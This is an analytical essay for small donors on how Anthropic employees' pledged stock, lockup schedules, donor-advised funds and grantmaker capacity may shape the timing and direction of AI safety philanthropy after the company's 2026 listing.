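Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days from the prospectus. It would end on 17 May 2027, but could end sooner, once Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results. The lockup lifts in stages, apparently to avoid heavy selling on a single day. The share counts below come from MarketWatch and are upper limits on what holders may sell.

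| Date | Shares that leave the lockup |
|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion |
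| 17 May 2027 at the latest | The rest of most holders' shares |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | The rest of the founders' shares |

As the first row shows, staff and other insiders could sell 315 million shares immediately, more than the 242 million that employees have pledged. Pollard's report that many employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring can still be right, because 315 million is a small part of the 15.5 billion shares that the lockup agreements cover. That larger figure includes shares that holders could obtain later through options and similar rights. Nobody outside the company yet knows how many shares staff sold in November, or whether any of the proceeds went to charity.

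The winter releases are also hard to interpret, because they cover both Class A shares and Class N shares, whose holders are mainly Anthropic's strategic business partners. Some of the stock released in December and January will therefore belong to companies with no plans to give it away. By 2 February the releases add up to about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the total, and the batch after the annual results brings that to about a fifth. Employees could make large gifts before spring, but most of the stock will still be locked up.

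US tax rules may bring a little of the money forward. An employee who sold shares in November has a large taxable gain for 2026, and a gift to a DAF by 31 December would reduce her tax bill. Her DAF would hold the money in January, but she would still be under no pressure to recommend a grant.

Adam Nash runs Daffy, a DAF provider that works with Anthropic. He expects people who work in AI to give faster than earlier generations of donors did, because they can already see what AI is doing. Nash sells DAFs, so he would naturally be optimistic about how people use them. The forum writer who looked at Anthropic's DAFs in March expected very large-scale giving to start three to nine months after a listing, which is between mid-February and mid-August 2027 if counted from 19 November.

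Some forecasters have predicted that charities will have received much less, even by 2030. Manifold's *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* (2026) is a prediction market in which people bet play money on the total from founders, employees and the match by the end of 2030. The middle of the traders' range was just over $3 billion. They put the chance of more than $30 billion at 13%, and the chance of nothing at 6%.

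The market deserves little weight. It had about a dozen traders, who were still discussing Anthropic's listing as a future event, and some of them warned others not to base decisions on it. Its rules also lower the answer, because a gift to a DAF or foundation doesn't count until the money reaches a charity, and the market's creator has to be able to verify each gift. One trader guessed that the true total would be about $5 billion but that the creator would be able to confirm only about $500 million. Still, that trader had thought about how slowly DAF money can move, and $5 billion is less than 7% of the $76 billion in employee pledges and matches.

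### What moved before the listing

According to the same forum writer, staff sold about $5 billion of the $6 billion in stock that Anthropic allowed in the February 2026 tender offer. Each person could sell up to $10 million before tax. Staff also told their DAFs to sell Anthropic stock, but a cap held those sales to $250 million in total, less than staff wanted to sell. The writer didn't know whether Anthropic or the DAF provider had imposed the cap.

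If that is right, the $250 million was all the cash that the rules let employees' DAFs raise, and reluctance to give was not what kept donations small in early 2026. The sum was large enough to matter to AI safety, at about 14% of what the field's funders expect to give in 2026, though it could also go to other causes the employees care about. Employees also had cash from their personal sales, perhaps $5 million each after tax for those who sold the maximum.

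Staff had few ways around the restrictions, and their contracts ruled out borrowing against the stock. The forum writer mentioned one possible workaround, in which a donor with cash lets an Anthropic employee direct her giving now, and he lets her direct some of his after the listing. The employee could then fund something urgent a year early. But neither side could enforce the deal, and the writer thought such trades tend to go badly between people who only partly share each other's aims. A small donor would give up control of her money now for a promise that depends on the lockup, the share price and the employee's continued goodwill.

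Anthropic's accounts give some further evidence that it expects to pay for the match. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that when the company shared its finances with prospective investors, it disclosed an expense for charity, which is non-cash because Anthropic pays in shares. A company has more reason to be careful with its accounts than with a press release. But the expense doesn't show when DAFs will sell the shares and pass the money on to charities.

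A much smaller gift from Anthropic shows how large the gap can be between what is pledged and what charities have received. In November 2026 the company pledged $50 million to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation, for nonprofits in the Bay Area through 2027. The first payments, to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local recipients, came to $500,000. Even with a named foundation, a fixed period and no lockup, working charities had received 1% of the pledge when Canelakes wrote about it later that month, though the rest may well arrive on schedule.

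### How well did anyone predict the listing?

Most donors who planned around Anthropic's listing guessed too late a date. In December 2025, Kaufman used a forecast with a median listing date of June 2027. By March 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave a 67% chance of a listing that year. The forum writer thought that probability was slightly too high, and expected the company to be worth about $900 billion if it listed at the end of the year.

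On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, without giving a price or a date. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that companies usually avoid listing in August, but that Anthropic was one of the few that could list at almost any time. By September, according to the share-trading company Forge Global, Reuters was reporting that Anthropic might begin marketing its shares in mid-October. When the S-1 became public on 26 October, Sataua reported that Anthropic was expected to list around Thanksgiving at a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. It listed a week before Thanksgiving, at the bottom of that range.

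The June 2027 median meant that traders saw an even chance of an earlier listing, so the earlier listing doesn't show that they were wrong. But a donor who treated the median as a date and added a six-month lockup would have expected large employee gifts from about December 2027. She might have spread her own early giving over two years. The lockup now ends by mid-May 2027, so she has lost about seven months of the period in which her gifts would have counted most.

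The forum writer predicted the lockup better than the price. In March he expected Anthropic to let staff sell only a tiny amount in the first six months, which is close to what the company did, but Anthropic listed at about two thirds more than his $900 billion figure. The timing of the rest of the windfall is also easier to forecast than its size, because contracts and filings establish the dates fairly well, while the amount depends on a share price that rose by more than a third between 23 November and 4 December.

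### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $130 billion in October 2026. That figure looks out of date because it implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion after a funding round in March (Ruwitch, 2026), which would make the stake worth about $222 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a valuation of $730 billion, apparently because it excluded the new money from investors. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $190 billion.

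The foundation's $222 billion stake is larger than the Anthropic founders' pledges were on 4 December, and more than seven times as large as the stock that Anthropic's employees have pledged. A nonprofit already owns these shares, so they don't depend on a donor keeping a pledge.

Yet nonprofit ownership has not led to fast spending. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, roughly 0.1% of its stake. If the foundation spent a tenth of its stake each year, the rate used for the $37 billion estimate for the whole windfall, it would give away about $22 billion annually across all causes. It would first have to turn stock in a private company into cash, and its directors may be in no rush to sell a holding that has grown so quickly. They also lack two of an Anthropic employee's incentives to act, a donation match and a tax deduction.

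One board controls the OpenAI Foundation's giving, so a single vote could send billions to AI safety or medical research, or leave the money invested for another year. Thousands of Anthropic staff, by contrast, will each choose their own causes, DAFs and timing, so their gifts should be spread over time, and one person changing their mind will hardly affect the total. The foundation's giving is therefore less even and harder to forecast, but easier for a small donor to follow once the foundation publishes its grants.

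Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna of Good Ventures, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. They have not disclosed the nonprofit's name or the size of the stake, and none of the totals above include it.

The estimates of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matches cover only Anthropic. OpenAI's employees still depend on occasional tender offers, so unlike Anthropic's employees, they have no schedule of dates when a large amount of stock becomes available to give.

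In June 2026, the Inquirer expected OpenAI to go public within the year, and Axios thought OpenAI would probably have published its own S-1 by the time Anthropic set its IPO price. In mid-October, Olson still described OpenAI's listing as upcoming. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with a 180-day lockup like Anthropic's, most of its employees would be free to give their stock in December 2027, about seven months after most of Anthropic's employees.

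## Which AI safety work is the money likely to reach?

Anthropic's employees have promised their stock to charity without committing it to AI safety, and days after the listing Pollard still found their priorities unclear. Charities outside AI safety are preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged to supply recipients with many more mobile phones, and the director of Wild Animal Initiative has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for global health in future.

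Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give wherever their money will do the most good. Those ties don't tell us much about AI safety's share of the giving, because the movement also favours global health, as AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out. The Information's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare and Other Obscure Causes* suggests that work on wild animals could benefit too. Dario Amodei's early giving was to global health. In 2010 he wrote a blog post about whether to give $10,000 to a group preventing tuberculosis or to one vaccinating African children, according to Shultz's *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026).

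Shultz, who dislikes the movement, also cites the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees and found that when they discussed the listing, they mostly talked about where to donate. That is good evidence that they take giving seriously, but not of what they will choose. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026. That is more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined, but still well under 1% of Anthropic's current workforce.

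### A rough estimate of the yearly flow

The most specific guesses come from forum posts. In March 2026, the forum writer who advises donors guessed that about a tenth of Anthropic, worth $100 billion if the company reached $1 trillion, would in effect belong to donors focused on the long-term future, most of whom care about AI safety. He warned that his numbers were wild guesses. A later post, also written before the listing, lowered the figure to about 7%. It assumed that founders would spend 17% of their holdings on good AI safety work, and that staff had pledged 65% of theirs but would donate only 14% well. The rest of the 7% came from investors who already fund AI safety.

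The useful figure is the proportion, which is about a fifth for both founders and staff. Founders have pledged 80% of their stock, and the 17% compares with that 80%. For staff, the proportion is 14 out of 65. The totals look less reliable, because the post implies that staff have pledged nearly 16% of the company, while the pledges and matches in TechCrunch's later estimate come to less than 5%.

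*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate of $76 billion in employee pledges and matches, at about $95 a share. The table below shows this amount multiplied by the fraction that donors pay out each year and then by the fraction that goes to AI safety, in billions of dollars a year.

| Paid out each year | 10% to AI safety | 20% to AI safety | 40% to AI safety |
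|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($3.8 billion) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% ($7.6 billion) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% ($15.2 billion) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If they kept giving at that rate, the lowest figure in the table would raise the field's income by about a fifth, the middle one by about 80% and the highest more than fourfold. In the two-year model, with savings earning 4%, a dollar given before the money arrives is worth more than a dollar saved for a year. In the middle case, it is worth 73% more on the logarithmic curve and 29% more on the square-root curve. In the lowest case, it is worth 16% and 6% more, respectively.

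All three inputs are guesses to some extent. The pledge total is a journalist's estimate, and using the 4 December share price would raise every figure by about a quarter. The payout rate could be anything, since DAFs have no deadline for making grants. Ransohoff's original essay, *The third wave of American philanthropy*, assumes 10%, while the 5% row is close to the minimum that US law sets for private foundations. AI safety's share is the least certain of the three, and a donor who doubts the forum guesses has little else to base an estimate on.

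One other source points to the upper part of the table. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. $20 billion over five years, for example, would be $4 billion a year. But the tens of billions include investments as well as gifts, and money from donors with no connection to Anthropic. The estimate also comes from a funder that was recruiting people to help spend the money.

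The table leaves out the founders, whose pledges would add about $2.6 billion a year at the middle rates, though probably not before late 2027. It also leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which may not pay for any outside safety research.

### Why so little of it can pay for lobbying

Employees' matched stock has to go to charity, and DAFs in practice give to 501(c)(3)s, which are allowed to do only limited lobbying. Tax law also strongly favours ordinary charities for now, because donors can deduct their gifts and avoid tax on the stock's gain. Ellen Aprill calls this a double benefit in UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue, so the rules could change.

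Because of the match, some employees can give far more to a research nonprofit than to a lobbying group. The engineer who joined in early 2024 can turn her $100 share into $400 for the nonprofit, or sell it and give $70 to the lobbying group. For her to prefer the lobbying group, it would have to do about 5.7 times as much good per dollar, compared with about 2.9 times for her colleague on the 1-to-1 terms. The tax deduction raises both thresholds further. One Anthropic employee who pledged half their equity to 501(c)(3)s has since wondered publicly whether that was a mistake, because political gifts might be worth more than the match and the tax break combined.

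Employees can still make political gifts from their salaries or from shares they sell. Transformer reported that by March 2026 they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. Anthropic itself had given about fifty times as much, $20 million, to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

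The established funders are not well placed to fill the gap either. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and US law makes it hard for private foundations to fund lobbying. Coefficient has more freedom than a foundation but has rarely used it to fund 501(c)(4)s. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), a forum post written for individual donors, reports one notable example from a search of Coefficient's grants database, a $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

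### Should small donors move from research to advocacy?

That post argues that they should, because safety research protects people only if AI companies use it, and companies under competitive pressure will skip anything costly unless the law requires it. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. As an example of the effect of this lobbying, the post cites a bill that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to rival countries. The bill passed the Senate as part of a larger defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

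The spending comparison overstates the imbalance somewhat. Companies that lobby on AI also seek things that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as favourable rules on copyright and data centres, and the comparison counts only one group on the other side. But the gap is more than 300 to 1, so it would probably still be large after adjusting for both.

The post also calculates how much a donor gives up by choosing a 501(c)(4). Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) can deduct all but the first $25,000, because from 2026 the deduction excludes gifts worth up to 0.5% of income. At a rate of 35% she saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), which would need to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the $1 million gift.

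The threshold is lower for a small donor. Suppose she earns $150,000, gives $10,000 and itemises her deductions at a 24% rate. The first $750 isn't deductible and deducting the rest saves her $2,220, so a 501(c)(4) needs to do only about 1.3 times as much good per dollar as a 501(c)(3). If she doesn't itemise, as most Americans don't, the threshold is close to 1. For an early Anthropic employee with unmatched room under her cap, it is 5.7. So even if the two donors agreed about what each organisation achieves, it could make sense for the employee to fund research and the small donor to fund lobbying.

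The post counted only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient made from its AI fund in 2025, but the author had searched for the word "policy". A commenter named several large grants that the search had missed, including ones to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author accepted the correction but replied that all of those grants went to 501(c)(3)s.

Another reader thought the line between research and advocacy mattered more than the tax categories, and the author agreed. Groups such as PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, and Palisade Research are 501(c)(3)s that try to influence the public, and the reader considered them short of money too. If that is right, the main reason advocacy groups are short of money can't be the tax code, since DAFs are allowed to fund these 501(c)(3)s, but that large funders like them less. *Where I Am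 Donating in 2025*, by a small donor who had published a report on AI policy and advocacy groups, similarly describes such work as much more neglected than technical research.

Advocacy isn't a good use of money just because it's neglected, and a small donor will struggle to tell which groups are effective. A lobbyist's most important conversations are private, and when a bill fails, outsiders can rarely tell who stopped it. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had to close. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames the closure on funders who set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy, but also on the group's own hiring mistakes. An outside donor would have found it hard to tell those two explanations apart.

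Advocacy can also do harm, for instance by making a cause look extreme to the officials whose support it needs, whereas a weak research paper usually goes unread. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* thought PauseAI, especially its American branch, was likely to do more harm than good. The commenter presumably knew the field, but also ran another organisation that was looking for donors, which is a reason for caution.

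A donor who accepts the argument may still find that their gift is too small for some groups. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, was taking only gifts of $100,000 or more when *Stop donating to AI safety research* recommended it. Other groups welcome small gifts. One listed in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* wanted individual donations of any size because they would show that it had broad support. A hundred gifts of $100 may help such a group more than one cheque for $10,000, and the windfall can't easily replace them.

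The post also cites an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, that gifts to politicians and political action committees are about five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The post's author had not verified this estimate, and nobody has published the evidence needed to check it. Only US citizens and permanent residents can make these political gifts, and donors' names are public.

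Moving some small gifts to advocacy seems reasonable, mainly because small donors give up so little by doing it. The case depends on finding a group whose work the donor can judge, and it may weaken as large funders give more to advocacy. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

### Will donors from the labs avoid their critics?

Most of these employees will still own Anthropic stock, and many will still work there, when they choose which nonprofits to support. Transformer expects them to favour groups that test models for dangerous abilities, do alignment research (which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) or write rules that companies can accept. It expects much less money to go to PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI, which all oppose the race to build more powerful systems.

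The critics' concern holds even if everyone is acting in good faith. Someone who thought building frontier AI was indefensible would probably not have joined Anthropic, and colleagues and friends there will tend to reinforce the view that careful companies can manage the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He has also written that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims. A reviewer that depends on those donors may hesitate to publish a finding that would lower the value of the donors' shares, even if none of them complains.

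One reply is that Anthropic's leaders have said they would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, so some work towards a slowdown is consistent with the company's stated position. Another is that its employees have varied views and have backed politicians who want to regulate the AI industry. Anthropic supports some of that regulation, though, so this doesn't show that they would fund the company's opponents. Finally, the employee who regretted the pledge argued that personal wealth adds little bias, because an altruistic employee already wants the stock to rise so that everyone else can donate more. That is not very reassuring, because even if an individual's greed may not matter, it implies that the whole group of donors shares an interest in Anthropic's success.

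One forum writer has proposed a test of who is right. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic stock should make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than the rest. There will be very little data until the lockup ends. But most donors employed at Anthropic will very likely not fund campaigns to stop Anthropic's work, and a small donor can act on that narrower prediction before then.

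### Who will refuse the money, or never be offered it?

Some nonprofits turn down donations that could compromise them. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it had usually been stricter than this. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and, currently, from their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

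A policy of refusing money from Anthropic and OpenAI stock can be hard to enforce, because a donor-advised fund can pass on a grant without naming the donor. A group that enforces such a policy will need independent donors as much after the stock wealth reaches charities as before, and more if groups that accept the money start offering the same researchers higher pay.

Very small projects face a different problem. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, not through applications, so a newcomer whom its staff don't know, such as a student who needs six months' rent, may never come up. Coefficient is also making larger grants. Most of its catastrophic-risk teams' grants above $20 million date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It can move fast for a new project with a famous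 founder. It approved $10 million for an institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him.

Thousands of Anthropic employees could in principle fund individuals such as students, and in San Francisco they may well meet them socially. But a donor-advised fund (DAF) can't make grants to individuals, so a student would need a nonprofit willing to receive the money and pass it on. A small donor can give her own money directly to the student, but she can't deduct it.

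Groups outside the United States may also miss out. A DAF can support a foreign charity, but its administrator has to do extra checks or go through an American intermediary. Policy groups also have a reason to seek other funders. Coefficient Giving says that organisations working on European policy benefit from identifiably European funders, and an adviser to the European Commission would have obvious reasons not to depend on shareholders in an American AI company. One reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research* had five or six years' experience of advocacy and lobbying in Britain, but had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in up to a year of looking. This is only one case, but it is consistent with there being few paid advocacy jobs outside Washington.

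### How much better can an outside donor do?

In an article of 2 October 2025 inviting new funders into the field, Coefficient said that when outside funders asked for advice, it could typically recommend opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". Donors often hear this repeated as a claim that independent money achieves two to five times as much as Coefficient's, but Coefficient was comparing those opportunities with the least valuable grants Good Ventures was making, not with its average grant. The article doesn't show how Coefficient calculated the range.

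It gives four reasons for the multiple. Good Ventures declines to fund some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Many organisations need a wider mix of funders to be credible. Independent donors can correct Coefficient's mistakes, as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did by supporting technical work that Coefficient was slow to fund. Finally, the field as a whole is short of money, but this can't explain the multiple, because a shortage makes Good Ventures' dollars more valuable too.

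The second reason could account for a good part of it. Some grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. If that extra dollar would otherwise have gone to one of Good Ventures' marginal grants, the other donor has nearly doubled the value of her gift without finding a better project.

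Todd reached a similar figure using a different method. He estimated that in a 2024 round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, organisations that Good Ventures wouldn't support had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. A higher bar means the best project to miss out was that much better. Together, the two estimates make a multiple of around two believable for late 2024 and 2025, though they aren't independent, because Todd and Coefficient know each other's work well.

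A small donor shouldn't assume that the multiple applies to her in December 2026. Coefficient was trying to recruit people who give at least $250,000 a year, and it offered them tailored advice. Many Anthropic employees will soon fit that description. As they fund the recommended opportunities, starting with the best, the multiple will shrink. The implicit match will disappear for any nonprofit that gains enough new donors that Good Ventures' share of its funding is no longer a worry.

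### Which small gifts lose most value after the windfall?

A donation to an American 501(c)(3) that does technical research, accepts money from lab employees and is well known in San Francisco will probably lose the most value once the windfall arrives. The match, the tax rules, and the donors' interests and contacts all favour such groups. But that is a reason to give early only if the gift is valuable now. Redwood has more than $70 million for two years, and an extra $5,000 may achieve little there in either year. The best candidates for an early gift are similar research and training groups that are still waiting for a large funder to assess them, or that need other donors before they can accept more from Good Ventures.

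It is harder to predict how much money will reach lobbying groups. Little of the money from the match and the DAFs will go to them, but they are so small that a little of the employees' other money could greatly expand their budgets. If 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees each sold some unpledged stock and gave $1 million to 501(c)(4)s, the total would be $53 million, about 170 times what the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent on lobbying in 2025. A small donor who funds mainstream lobbying therefore can't assume it will stay neglected.

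Gifts to campaigns to halt AI development, watchdogs that refuse lab money, individuals without a nonprofit behind them and policy groups abroad should lose the least value when the stock money arrives. A donor who prefers these recipients has much less reason to rush to give before the lockup ends. The recipients' own deadlines matter more, such as a vote on a bill or the month when a campaign would otherwise have to lay off its staff.

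## How quickly can the field put the money to use?

After a donor decides to fund AI safety research, someone has to find and evaluate a project. The project then has to hire and train people before the research can start.

Grantmakers often have to help create the projects they fund. Jason Gross asked Coefficient for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Jake Mendel, who handled the request, encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and a colleague $1 million. The two later founded Theorem, a startup that works on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. Mendel told this story in a recruiting post, *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), so he had good reason to choose a success. But Muehlhauser also wrote, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that spotting a gap and recruiting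 a founder to fill it takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for that work.

Funders take anywhere from days to months to judge a project. BlueDot Impact, which began large-scale grantmaking in 2026, decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, according to Manifund's bulletin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September.

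Hiring and training can take years. MATS was a side project run by students in 2019, when it received its first grant from Coefficient, for $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

### How many people judge grants?

In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including managers, advisers and people in similar jobs raised the total to between 70 and 90.

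Manifund's November figures are newer and broader. Its staff counts for 13 funders add up to about 140 full-time equivalents, including a share of operations and communications staff. Those funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or $13 million per person. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams. If it commits $1 billion, they will each have to place about $23 million.

The number of grantmakers has grown much more slowly than the money. Asya Bergal wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that her team of 11 made up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies a total of about 33. If her count and Manifund's are comparable, Coefficient's AI grant staff grew by about 30% while its commitments nearly tripled. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating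 through the ECF*, and by November listed ten people in its AI programme.

In 2025, staff and money had grown together on Mendel's technical safety team, and the team thought its impact per dollar had held steady. A colleague's comment on his post suggests how that could happen. Mendel knew two research areas better than the colleague did, so Coefficient could make more and better grants in them. New grantmakers often make it possible to fund a neglected area, instead of reviewing the same applications.

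That evidence is about adding people. It doesn't show what happens when each person has to grant twice as much money, as Coefficient's staff are doing in 2026. They have managed this partly by making very large grants and partly by simplifying approvals. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. Bigger, faster grants aren't necessarily worse, but nobody has yet published a comparison.

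Coefficient has found it hard to hire. When it offered Mendel his job, he was the only candidate left. In May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied, even though Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. It can hire people straight from university, but only as many as its experienced staff can manage. In September Coefficient said it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, possibly because it was between hiring rounds.

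The OpenAI Foundation has even fewer people to handle its expected $250 million. Manifund could find only three publicly named staff on the team responsible. Across all its programmes, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments by late September and paid out nearly $200 million.

New funders also compete with nonprofits for staff. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, 2 December 2026) describes funders with AI wealth recruiting from nonprofits at salaries those nonprofits could never match. Such hiring can add grantmakers while reducing the number of people available to do the work that grants fund. Funders recruit from one another too. The head of AI safety at Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. By 1 November, Schmidt had named no successor and announced no winners from its three 2026 safety funding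 calls, two of which were due in the summer, though the delays may have other causes.

### Could existing funders simply spend more?

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a shortage of grantmakers explains why good organisations lack money. Replying to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people part-time, sometimes including him, to study applications for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient should be able to use it too, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

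Muehlhauser answered that the fund's recommenders mostly respond to applications, while his new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and starting organisations. Coefficient also can't re-examine every grantee's needs every few months. This explains why Coefficient is short of staff, but Alexander is still partly right, because giving more to an organisation that everyone already trusts takes little investigation. Coefficient has decided that many such gifts fall below its bar, or that its staff have more valuable work to do, and another funder could reasonably decide otherwise.

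Part-time judges have since moved a lot more money. Twelve of them recommended $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, against a forecast of $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons, a similar scheme announced in July with Alexander among its 15 evaluators, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Together, the two rounds come to about 6% of the year's expected giving. But the head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators wanted to fund had not gone forward.

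Very small projects seem to be limited more by a lack of money than by reviewers' ability to judge them. Grantmaking.ai, a new initiative, received 581 applications for a $1 million round that closed in July. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 33 received money, Manifund reports. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, which a few hundred small donors could raise. The reviewers may have had a lower bar than Coefficient's, and some of the projects may have since found money elsewhere.

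### What can an early gift prepare?

Coefficient says one reason to spend before the new donors arrive is that hiring and planning take time. Whether a small donor's gift has the same effect depends on what would have happened to the new donors' money without it.

Suppose a research group spends $2 million a year and can at most double its budget each year, because each new researcher needs about a year before supervising anyone else. Large gifts from Anthropic stock will be available in January 2028. To be ready to expand by then, the group must spend $300,000 during 2027 on a manager and recruiting.

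- If donors give the $300,000 now, the group can use $4 million in 2028 and $8 million in 2029.
- If they don't, it starts preparing when the large gifts arrive, and can use $2 million in 2028 and $4 million in 2029.

The early gift lets the group use an extra $2 million in 2028. That isn't $2 million of extra good, because the later donors would have done something else with the money. Let v be the good a dollar does at this group and u the good it would have done in its next best use. Preparing the group then adds

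$2 million × (v − u).

If v is 1, an ordinary gift of $300,000 does 300,000 units of good. This example assumes that the money spent on preparation directly does the same amount. If the next best use is 80% as good, preparation adds 400,000 units, and the early gift does about 2.3 times as much good as an ordinary one. If the next best use is 95% as good, preparation adds only 100,000 units, and the multiple falls to about 1.3.

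The preparation might also make no difference, either because a large funder would have paid for it anyway or because the stockholders never give to this group. If each has a 50% chance, independently of the other, the expected benefit is a quarter of the 400,000 units, and the multiple is again about 1.3. Counting 2029 too would raise the multiple, because the group would still be a year ahead, though no group keeps doubling for long.

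If the money never comes, the group will have hired for an expansion it can't afford, as some organisations did before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. A $5,000 gift is a sixtieth of what this group needs, so it will do very little to prepare the group unless other donors also give or the group can start with less.

Some evidence suggests that paying for training brings people into the field. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, and a quarter named a university group. But Bergal's job is to make such grants, and the survey left out people who attended the same programmes and then did something else. The survey also doesn't show how many respondents would have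 taken up this work anyway.

A modest grant can help start an organisation that later donors can fund, as in one of the careers she describes. The founder of Apollo Research began doing safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants typically ran from $10,000 to $150,000. He trained at MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo, which is now one of the five organisations that Alexander thinks could use another $10 million.

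Some organisations can grow much faster than the group in the example. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year. A group that can triple so quickly gains little from a head start. But Coefficient had already given BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025, and courses are probably easier to expand than research that needs close supervision.

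Large funders are already paying for a lot of preparation. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in September, looks for people to found new safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A small donor can add little there, but could do more for a training programme too new or small to interest Coefficient, or for a fund that employs its own grantmakers.

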